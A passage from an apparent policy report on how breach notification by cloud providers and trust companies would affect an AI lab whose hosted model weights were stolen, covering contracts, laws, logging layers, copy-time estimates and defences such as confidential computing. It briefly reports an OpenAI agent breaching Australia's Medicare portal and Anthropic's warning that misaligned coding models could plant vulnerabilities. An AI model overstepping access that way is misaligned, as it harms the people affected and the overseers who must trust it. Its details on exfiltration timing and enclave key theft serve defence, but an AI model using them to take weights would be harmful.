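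They were also lucky to lose so little. Comodo could revoke nine certificates and carry on, and 1Password could say that its vaults were safe. RSA and DigiNotar would have had to admit that they could no longer vouch for their products. Candour does a company less harm when the loss is small, so these good examples are weak evidence of how the same companies would behave after a large one.

### Have providers improved since 2011?

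Among victims in general, the median time to notice an intruder fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to one summary of *M-Trends 2026*. Better monitoring probably explains part of the drop, but a ransom note also reveals an intrusion, so a rise in extortion would shorten the median even if victims' monitoring stayed the same.

Trust providers show no such trend.

| Breach | Noticing delay | Notice delay | Full-account delay |
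|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2025 | Unknown | Disputed; written notices came 18 days after the hacker's post | No agreed account |
| SonicWall, 2025 | Unknown | At most 16 days | 21 days |
| F5, 2025 | About 20 months, by unofficial accounts | 67 days | None so far; first account appears to stand |
| 1Password, 2026 | Unknown | 6 days, if recognition came on 19 November | Too early to tell |

RSA took 13 days to notice its intruders in 2011 and one more day to announce the theft. F5 was slower at both 14 years later, and Comodo was even faster than RSA. A handful of cases is too few to show that providers have become slower, especially since newer reporting rules reveal breaches that companies might once have kept secret. But these cases don't suggest that providers have become faster either.

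Some companies told customers more than RSA did. RSA never said which devices were at risk, while SonicWall gave customers the serial numbers of affected firewalls and ranked them by urgency. 1Password's list of stolen data was far more useful than RSA's reference to "certain information". Oracle's notices were the obvious exception.

Customers still often need such details. In the first two days of December 2026, two more providers were dealing with breaches that put customers' keys at risk. Acquia, which hosts websites, told customers to replace security keys after an attack, according to DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026). A breach at easyDNS, which manages internet domain names, exposed keys that customers use to access Amazon's cloud, according to Arghire's *easyDNS Data Breach Impacts Customer Information* (2026).

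The slow detection at these five companies is therefore typical, and targets of espionage may take even longer to detect a breach. First estimates are often too low, though F5 seems to have avoided this. It is least clear whether other companies knowingly leave things out, because the evidence that RSA, DigiNotar and Microsoft did so came from former executives, court-tested investigations or a government inquiry, and few breaches receive that much scrutiny.

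## What are cloud providers and AI labs obliged to report?

An AI lab that keeps its weights on a cloud provider's machines would rely mainly on its contract with the provider to learn of a theft. The laws that cover providers mostly protect personal data or investors, or require reports to the authorities rather than to customers. A lab can't report a theft it doesn't know about, and even when it does know, California and New York require a report only if the theft has caused harm. An EU code of practice goes further, but it is voluntary.

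### Providers' standard terms

The table compares four sets of published terms: Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*; the European Sovereign Cloud terms from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025); Microsoft's guidance on its data protection addendum; and the *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) from CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out computers for AI.

| Provider | What counts as an incident | Clock starts | Time allowed | Would stolen weights count? |
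|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "A breach of Google's security" that exposes customer data | Google becomes aware | "Promptly and without undue delay" | Yes |
| Amazon (European Sovereign Cloud) | "A breach of AWS's security" that exposes personal data | Amazon becomes aware | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |
| Microsoft | "A breach of security" involving customer data | Microsoft formally declares an incident | 72 hours | Probably |
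| CoreWeave | Harm to personal data or its safeguards that counts as a breach under privacy law | CoreWeave becomes aware | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |

Amazon's addendum also uses the term "Customer Data", but defines it as personal data that the customer uploads. A lab could argue that its weights contain personal data, because models can memorise parts of their training material. Europe's privacy regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. But a lab would not want to rely on that argument to be told of a breach. If an intruder who reached the weights also reached users' conversations, the provider would have to report the breach, but not necessarily the loss of the weights.

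In its general customer agreement, which applies outside such addenda, AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. The sections on security and privacy do not commit AWS to telling customers about a breach. The agreement also excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and limits most damages to the previous 12 months' fees. A lab whose weights cost far more to develop than to store would therefore recover little of its loss from AWS.

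None of the four providers promises to report a mere suspicion. Microsoft's 72-hour deadline starts running the latest, because it runs from when Microsoft decides to declare an incident. In 2023 Microsoft discovered the misuse of its signing key ten days after the State Department called. If it had declared an incident only then, the 72 hours would have ended 13 days after the call, though it in fact warned some victims sooner. Microsoft also lists a risk to other customers among the limits on its 72-hour timetable, and says some details may come later. Google similarly may send what it knows first and the rest as it learns more.

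The Google and Amazon definitions leave another gap because they cover only breaches of the provider's own security. A thief who logs in with a lab's stolen password has breached the lab's security instead. That is roughly what happened to LastPass on Amazon's cloud. Amazon raised an alert anyway, but a lab in that position might have no contractual right to an alert.

A prompt notice can still miss the right person. Amazon may send it to any of the customer's administrators, by any means it chooses, and the customer is responsible for keeping their contact details up to date. Customers can fail to do this, as LastPass's outdated mailing list shows.

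### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

Large labs negotiate their own contracts, most of which are secret. CoreWeave has filed redacted copies of its Meta and OpenAI contracts with the US securities regulator. The OpenAI contract shows how much a large customer can improve on the standard terms.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI defines an incident to include unauthorised access to the other company's confidential information, largely regardless of the cause. Confidential information includes technical material that a reasonable person would recognise as confidential, so OpenAI's weights would almost certainly qualify. CoreWeave's standard terms would probably not cover the same theft of a smaller lab's weights.

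CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI comes closer than the standard terms to requiring notice of a suspected breach. Its definition of an incident also covers unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facilities that are associated with OpenAI's confidential information, so CoreWeave would have to report such a break-in even without evidence that the intruder had reached the information. CoreWeave must also monitor its own systems for suspicious activity, but it does not have to report all of it to OpenAI.

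CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of incidents in writing "without undue delay". The next words are blacked out, so the public cannot tell whether they set a limit in hours. OpenAI must report incidents to CoreWeave within 72 hours. After an incident, CoreWeave must preserve the relevant records and investigate together with OpenAI. Similar obligations would have helped Microsoft's customers in 2023.

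The contract exempts breaches of confidentiality from its general limit on damages. This gives CoreWeave a strong reason to protect the weights, but also a reason to be cautious about admitting that it failed to. A clause stating that a notice is not by itself an admission of fault is meant to reduce that caution. Amazon and Google have similar clauses.

The contract's existence and terms are also confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to disclose them in a filing. Other labs' contracts with their providers may contain better or worse promises, but outsiders cannot check.

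### The laws that apply

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Clock starts | Time allowed | Would stolen weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Provider tells customer | Provider becomes aware | Without undue delay | Only if they contain personal data |
| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Provider tells a national authority | Provider becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a first warning | Probably |
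| US securities rule | Listed company tells the public | Company decides the incident is material | Four business days | If material to that company |
| US critical-infrastructure rule, not yet in force | Company tells CISA | Company reasonably believes an incident occurred | 72 hours | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Lab tells the state | Lab discovers the incident | 15 days | Only after death or injury |
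| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Lab tells the state | Lab determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Only if it causes harm |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Lab tells the EU's AI Office | Lab becomes aware | Five days | Yes |

### What the law requires of providers

Only the first rule in the table gives customers a general right to hear about a breach from their provider, and it covers only personal data. The EDPB's guidelines treat the customer as aware of the breach once the provider has reported it, and the customer then has 72 hours to notify its privacy regulator if the breach poses a risk to people. This is fair to the customer, but a slow provider also delays the report to the regulator.

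NIS2's reporting duties apply whether or not the data is personal. Within 72 hours, the provider must follow its first warning with a fuller notification, and it must submit a final report a month after that. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of data the service holds, and the theft of model weights meets that test.

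The duty to tell customers under NIS2 is narrower, applying, where appropriate, to incidents likely to harm the provision of the service. A thief can copy a file without interrupting the service, so a provider could argue that NIS2 did not require it to tell the lab. A European authority might therefore hear of the theft within a day, while the lab still depended on its contract with the provider for notice.

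The US securities rule has been in force since December 2023. The four days begin when a company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no fixed deadline for the decision. The Justice Department can also allow a company to delay disclosure for national security or public safety, as it did for F5.

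The theft of one lab's weights could be disastrous for the lab but immaterial to a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google's parent company, each of which takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A privately owned lab has no duty to assess whether the theft is material to its own business, but a listed lab would have to, because the rule also covers incidents on other companies' systems that it uses.

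The US incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure, such as power and communications, is still waiting for approval. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to complete it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Under the rule, the reporting period would begin when an organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which is earlier than when it formally declares an incident or finds it material. But the reports would go to CISA, which would decide whether to warn anyone else.

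### What the law requires of labs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Its definition of an incident, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), includes the theft of weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Large developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

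The law therefore requires a report too late to prevent the first injury. A thief can run the stolen model on private machines, so the lab may never learn that the model has hurt someone. SB 53 also has a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this too applies only to incidents that meet the definition. If a lab discovered that thieves were about to use its stolen weights in an attack, the law's wording would not seem to require a report until somebody was hurt.

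A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. It does not have to include the date the lab or its provider noticed the incident. Without that date, the state could not calculate how long the incident went unnoticed or tell whether the lab had met its own deadline. The public would learn even less, because the state's annual report gives only anonymised totals.

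New York's legislature originally passed a broader law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier definition under which compromised weights could count as a reportable incident, even if nobody had been injured, if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

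Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the current reporting duty as covering access to model weights that causes harm. According to Hochul's memo, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred, so a lab could investigate for a month before reaching that conclusion and still report on time. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which also notes that the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of separate state ones.

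The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the clearest of the three on weight theft. It lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which a lab must report even if no one is hurt. The duty to report applies once the lab reasonably suspects that its model was involved. After its first report, the lab must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

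Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents even if they have not signed, but it defines such incidents mainly by the harm they cause. A lab that had not signed could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

### How a slow provider moves the lab's deadline

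Suppose a thief copies a lab's weights from a provider's machines on 1 March 2027. Someone uses the copy to injure a person before the provider warns the lab, so all three rules apply. The lab concludes on the day of the warning that it has a reportable incident. The table shows the lab's deadlines if the provider takes as long to give a first warning as three of the companies did.

| Provider as slow as | Lab hears | New York deadline | EU code deadline | California deadline |
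|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (14 days) | 15 March | 18 March | 20 March | 30 March |
| Okta in 2022 (65 days) | 5 May | 8 May | 10 May | 20 May |
| LastPass (110 days) | 19 June | 22 June | 24 June | 4 July |

The lab can meet every deadline in the table, including one that falls 125 days after the theft. The report would come 12 days sooner under New York's rule than under California's, and 96 days sooner if the provider were as fast as RSA rather than as slow as LastPass. Lawmakers who want stolen weights reported quickly would therefore gain more by setting a deadline for providers than by shortening the one for labs.

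A vague first warning could delay the dates further. LastPass's warning of 30 November 2022 did not mention the vaults, and the company disclosed their theft 22 days later. A lab that received such a warning would have reason to investigate, but might not know enough to start the reporting period under New York's rule.

### Penalties for understated disclosures

Regulators have occasionally punished companies for how they described a breach. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined four companies for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the hack of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software.

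| Company | Penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions |
| Avaya | $1 million | Mentioned a limited number of emails but not at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described intrusions and their risks only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Left out what kind of source code the intruder took and how many encrypted credentials it accessed |

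Mimecast, which filters companies' email for threats, is the closest match to the five trust providers. It had disclosed its breach, but the SEC objected to what the disclosure left out. LastPass's first statements in 2022 similarly left out the stolen encrypted key, but the UK fined LastPass for poor security, not for misleading statements.

The penalties were small. Investors had paid about $5.8 billion for Mimecast in 2022, nearly 6,000 times its fine. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was using hindsight to punish companies for leaving out immaterial details. In November 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself. Companies deciding how much to disclose probably have less to fear from the SEC now than they did in 2024.

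These cases also protect investors rather than customers. A company could accurately describe its financial risk to investors and still omit the dates and file names its customers need.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations

Recommendations 14 to 20 in the Board's 2024 report on Microsoft dealt with disclosure and notifying victims. The Board wanted cloud providers to admit uncertainty, correct errors, and be more open with the government about incidents and with the public about flaws in their services. It also wanted better ways to warn victims.

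Cloud providers used to fix many flaws in their own services without announcing them, because customers had nothing to install. In June 2024 Microsoft began publishing critical flaws of this kind with standard public reference numbers, and Google's cloud business announced a similar policy that November. This helps customers judge how often a provider's defences fail, but not whether an intruder used a particular flaw against them.

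The recommendations had no legal force. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the Board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies, so the Board could no longer follow up on its recommendations. Losing an official body that could press a provider for a correction, as the Board had pressed Microsoft, may matter more to customers than whether providers adopt any one recommendation.

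### What labs disclose about their own incidents

Even if a provider promptly tells a lab about a breach, the lab may not disclose it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI's managers told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, who learned of the breach from the report about 15 months later.

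The managers reasoned that the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker also had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. These facts limited the harm, but the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge who the hacker was. Current state laws would probably not have required a report either, since the hacker took no weights and nobody was injured.

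In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, at least two months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Like a customer of a breached provider, the government had to wait to be told. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

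Both cases involve OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how other labs would behave. But they show that a lab can be as slow to warn outsiders as the trust providers were, even when it does not have to wait for a cloud company to disclose first.

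## If hosted model weights were stolen, who would notice?

A cloud provider would be more likely than the lab to notice thieves who came in through the provider's buildings, hardware or control software, while the lab would be more likely to notice thieves who used the lab's own accounts and programs. But if the provider were as slow to warn the lab as any of the five companies were to warn their customers, the thieves would probably have finished copying the weights before the warning arrived.

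### Who hosts the leading models

Hosted weights are model weights stored or run on machines that a company other than the lab owns or operates. The most detailed public account of this arrangement is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

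Anthropic's three main providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It can also use up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A draft filing also listed Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out computers for AI (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would buy computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon as well as CoreWeave. Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. Meta has large data centres and also rents from CoreWeave. These contracts do not show which models are on which machines, and the labs do not publish that information.

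Anthropic told investors that its relationship with its three main providers was "multifaceted and complex". They compete with it, have invested in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned that they might put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its business that could help them compete. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft.

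Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed that the company had delayed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). In an essay of 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more and said that no specific incident had prompted it (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

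Anthropic uses software to divide its work among its providers, so it depends less on any one of them. But each provider that holds a full copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. If five providers each had an independent 2% chance per year of losing a copy, the chance that at least one would lose it in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. For a lab with several providers, the least secure one sets that limit.

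### What each side can see

The table shows the usual division of work when a lab rents machines and runs its own programs on them. Host software means the programs that start, divide up and control the provider's machines. Key management is the service that holds the encryption keys for stored files.

| Layer | Who operates it | Who holds the logs | Could the lab see an intrusion there? |
|---|---|---|---|
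| Building | The provider or its landlord | The operator | No |
| Hardware | The provider | The provider | Rarely, for example if a machine fails |
| Host software | The provider | The provider | No |
| Storage | The provider; the lab decides who may read its files | The provider, which can share records of reads with the lab | Partly |
| Key management | Usually the provider; the lab sets the rules for its keys | The provider, which can share records of use with the lab | Partly |
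| The lab's own software | The lab | The lab, often on the provider's machines | Yes, if it looks |

The lab's programs run on top of the first three layers and have little or no way to inspect them. The lab would learn of an intrusion there only if the provider reported it or the intruder then did something visible in a higher layer. Microsoft's customers were in this position in 2023. They could not see that Microsoft had lost a signing key, but the State Department could see somebody using unusual software to read its mail.

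Storage logs are therefore the lab's best evidence. Amazon's and Google's clouds do not record most reads of individual files unless the customer turns this logging on, and the customer pays to keep the records. With logging on, a lab can see when someone requests its weights through the storage service, even with a valid login. LastPass's intruder used valid keys, and Amazon's logs still recorded the copying. The logs would not show an intruder who bypassed the storage service and reached the data through the host software.

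A provider may see a large transfer without knowing whether the lab ordered it, whereas the lab knows which of its programs should be reading the weights. A lab could set up an alarm like the State Department's more easily than the department did, because few programs have a reason to read a complete set of weights.

The lab sees less if the provider runs the model for it. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude and other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to Amazon's documentation, it copies each lab's model into accounts that Amazon staff operate, and the lab cannot enter those accounts or read Bedrock's logs. This keeps customers' conversations private from the lab, but it also means only Amazon could look for signs of theft there.

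The top layer, the only one Anthropic fully controls, also has problems. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and its filing warned that misaligned behaviour by those models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". If that happened, Anthropic's staff might know less about this layer than they think. An intruder who controls the machines underneath might also be able to alter any logs the lab keeps on them, which is why Fox-IT could not rely on DigiNotar's logs.

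Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence on the big clouds through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Other companies will provide the buildings and electricity and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing power from them, although Forlini described the programme as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centres. Depending on the contracts, Anthropic may gain more control over the host software, but it will still need those companies to tell it about a physical break-in.

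### Why nobody can cancel a stolen copy

The secrets that thieves took or misused at the five companies were valuable mainly because other systems accepted them. The stolen tokens, false certificates and old RSA codes became useless once those systems rejected them, although replacing RSA's devices took months.

Weights need no such acceptance, because anyone with a copy, suitable computers and the software to run it can use the model without contacting the lab. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zhou reported that Anthropic cut off every customer and restored access after the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could cut customers off because they were using the models on machines that it or its providers controlled, but this would not have stopped a stolen copy running elsewhere.

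In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people kept sharing them. Meta knew about the leak at once because the weights were posted in public. A spy who wanted the weights for private use would have no reason to post them, so a lab would need another way to detect the theft.

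Of the five cases, the theft of LastPass's vaults is the closest match to a theft of model weights, because LastPass could not recall the stolen copies and a lab couldn't either. But LastPass customers could make the contents useless by changing the passwords inside, and a lab has no equivalent step. A stolen model will remain as capable as when it was stolen, though it will lose commercial value as better models appear.

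### What early notice still buys

The most valuable use of an early warning is to stop a copy before it is complete. According to the former executives, RSA's employee cut the connection when the thieves had copied about half the data. That would have protected only some customers, since each stolen seed works without the others. But half of a model's weights are worth much less than half as much as the full set, because every answer depends on calculations in all the model's layers. A thief with enough computing power might be able to retrain the missing parts, but this could be slow and expensive.

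Even if an intruder has finished copying one model's weights, the lab can still protect its other models. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a lab will hold back a training run to improve security even without an incident. If a lab knew that an intruder was inside one provider, it could keep its new model off that provider's machines. That might be expensive, because Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The payments fall due only as the providers deliver the capacity. The contracts may also release Anthropic after a serious breach, but whether they do is not public.

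Governments could use a warning to prepare for whatever the model does well. If it is good at finding software flaws, they could ask power grid and hospital operators to install updates sooner. Such a warning would depend largely on the lab's judgment, because the state laws in California and New York require a report only after someone has been harmed.

Early notice also makes it easier to trace the thief. RSA's intruders sent the stolen files to a hacked machine at a hosting company, and investigators who reach such a machine quickly may find the files still there or learn where they went next. Investigators also need to collect logs before they expire. Microsoft gave its first warning in 2023, 35 days after the first known access. Its standard logs were kept for only 30 days, so those from the start of the intrusion were already gone.

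### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a file is:

time = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. Frontier labs do not publish the size of their models, but one terabyte would hold a trillion one-byte weights. Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2025, is about that size.

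At the higher speed, even a fast response may come too late. In January 2022 Okta suspended a Sitel engineer's account 70 minutes after an alert. A thief who started copying at the moment of the alert could have taken just over half the file in that time. The lower speed leaves time to act unless the provider takes weeks to warn the lab.

| Provider as slow as | First warning | Data copied by then at ten megabits | Slowest speed that finishes one terabyte by then |
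|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 14 days | 1.5 terabytes | 6.6 megabits |
| Okta in 2023 | 21 days | 2.3 terabytes | 4.4 megabits |
| Microsoft | 35 days | 3.8 terabytes | 2.6 megabits |
| Okta in 2022 | 65 days | 7.0 terabytes | 1.4 megabits |
| DigiNotar | 74 days | 8.0 terabytes | 1.3 megabits |
| LastPass | 110 days | 11.9 terabytes | 0.8 megabits |

The figures in the table are for a thief who starts copying on the first day of the intrusion and continues at a steady speed, without compressing the file or restarting, while nobody at the lab notices. A two-terabyte model would take twice as long to copy.

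The assumption about when copying starts is the least realistic, because intruders usually need time to find what they want. RSA's intruders had been inside for about 11 days when the employee cut them off. At ten megabits per second, a warning as fast as RSA's would come before the copying finished only if the thief had started it about five days or more after breaking in. With LastPass's delay, the thief would have had to wait 101 days before starting.

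A provider may also act before it warns anyone, and for that the noticing delay matters more. The shortest of the six was Okta's four days in 2022, by which time a thief copying at the lower speed would have had 43% of the file. RSA's employee cut the connection after about 11 days, and the other four delays were 19 days or longer. A thief would have had time to copy the whole file during each of those five delays.

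### OpenAI and Mixpanel

OpenAI has already had to wait for a supplier's findings, though the data involved was much less valuable than model weights. It used Mixpanel, a company that records how people use websites, on the site where software developers manage their OpenAI accounts.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November | Mixpanel detects a campaign of fraudulent text messages |
| 9 November | Mixpanel learns that an attacker has exported a dataset |
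| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the affected data |
| 26 November | OpenAI tells the public |

The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attacker had not entered OpenAI's systems or obtained passwords, payment details or the content of conversations. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned users to expect phishing.

At some point before 25 November, Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI's notice does not give the date, so how long Mixpanel took to notify it is unknown. Mixpanel delivered the data 16 days after discovering the theft. OpenAI needed the data to work out whom to warn, and published its notice a day after receiving it. In 16 days, an attacker could copy 1.7 terabytes at ten megabits per second.

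A lab whose weights were stolen would need less from its provider, because it already has the file and would not have to wait for a copy to see what the thief had taken. It could start work with just the file's name, the time of the transfer and the account involved, and a provider with good logs could send those within hours.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A large cloud provider may well be more secure than anything a lab could build, because it has more security staff and has been defending itself against governments for longer. Moving weights to a lab's own site could therefore make theft more likely, even though the lab would then hold all the logs. But size doesn't guarantee security, since Microsoft was one of the largest providers when it lost its signing key.

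Weights are also much larger than most of what the five companies lost. A signing key is a few kilobytes at most, so a terabyte of weights is hundreds of millions of times larger. RSA's employee noticed the theft because unusual data was leaving the network. A provider or lab that watches outgoing traffic has a better chance of noticing stolen weights than Microsoft had of noticing a stolen key. A slow copy could still go unnoticed in a data centre that sends out huge amounts of data every day.

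Having fewer customers should shorten the delay before a provider gives notice. LastPass had more than 25 million users to consider, while a cloud provider could phone the head of security at a lab that owes it $110 billion. Providers do treat important customers differently, as RSA did when it gave its defence customers priority for new devices. But a contract of that size also gives the provider more to lose by admitting a failure.

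A theft is harder to notice when it has only one victim. The intruders who breached Microsoft entered 22 organisations, and one of them raised the alarm. If each victim had an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of the 22 would notice is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. A thief who wants one lab's weights has to avoid detection by only one customer, the lab itself. The lab is probably much more likely to notice than the average customer, but it would need a 68% chance of noticing to match the group of 22.

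Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so a theft that damaged Anthropic would also cost them money. This gives them an extra reason to protect the weights, but also to delay bad news, since the news could lower the value of their stakes as well as harm their cloud businesses. They may have little formal power over what Anthropic itself discloses. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no votes. Its cover does not name the partners, but the cloud companies fit the description.

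The providers also compete with the labs, which has no close parallel in the five cases. The forum post on Anthropic's security commitments argued that the company had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, and that it probably could not. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied the same protections in its cloud environments as elsewhere. There is no public evidence that a provider has tried to take a lab's weights, and a provider that did would risk losing its other customers. But if a provider's employee copied the weights through the host software, most of the evidence would be in the provider's logs, and the lab would rely on the provider to report its own employee. None of the six breaches began that way, so their delays don't show how long such a report would take.

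## How can a lab depend less on its provider's word?

A lab can make stolen files unreadable, slow the copying, or collect evidence that the provider does not control. These measures work well against some thieves, but none fully protects weights while they are in use on a machine that the provider's staff can open. The lab also needs people who will act on an alarm, and a contract that requires the provider to report a suspected breach before confirming it.

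### Encryption keys the lab controls

A lab can encrypt its weights before storing them with the provider, and keep the key in a hardware device at its own site. A machine that needs to load the model requests the key from the device. Someone who copies the stored file or steals a disk gets only scrambled data. The lab also has its own record of every request, and it can refuse further requests if it suspects a theft.

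That record shows when the device released the key, but not what happened afterwards. A machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder in the host software can copy them from memory without contacting the device again. The main drawback is that if the device breaks down, machines that restart cannot load the model, so the lab needs spare devices elsewhere.

The lab can also have its key stolen. LastPass held the keys to the backups it kept in Amazon's cloud, and the thief got them through a LastPass engineer's home computer. According to the ICO, LastPass did not finish giving all its staff company-owned mobile devices until 31 December 2024, more than two years after the theft.

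### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights in memory. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted, so the host software and the provider's administrators cannot read it. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, the hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. A lab that controls its own keys can use attestation to decide which machines get them:

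1. The provider's machine starts the lab's program in a protected area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the program.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret attestation key, which the chip's maker vouches for.
3. The lab's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the lab approved.
4. If both are right, the device sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected program can read.

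The scheme fails if someone steals an attestation key. In autumn 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech stole such keys with an attack called TEE.fail, which works on the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. They placed a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and recorded the traffic. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with the extracted keys can run AI programs without protection. The lab's device would then send its decryption key to a machine whose memory the attacker could read.

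The attack requires control of the machine's operating system and physical access to the hardware, but the equipment costs less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a cryptography forum, put the time needed at 15 minutes. It also described the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. These would stop most strangers, but the guards work for the provider. Confidential computing therefore protects well against an intruder who breaks in over the network, but poorly against a provider's employee who can enter the building and control the host software.

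Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's version, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted data. According to the same timeline, machines with flaws that researchers had published months earlier still passed attestation in 2022. A lab should therefore keep its own list of acceptable chips and software versions instead of relying on the chip maker's judgment.

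A lab that uses confidential computing depends less on its cloud provider and more on the chip maker. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's version and noted that a user can switch it on with one command, without changing any programs. They also found that parts of it are proprietary and undocumented, which makes Nvidia's security claims hard for outsiders to check.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype of a related technique, which checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had tampered with the model or swapped it for another, but it would not detect theft, because copying the weights leaves the outputs unchanged.

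### Caps on outgoing data

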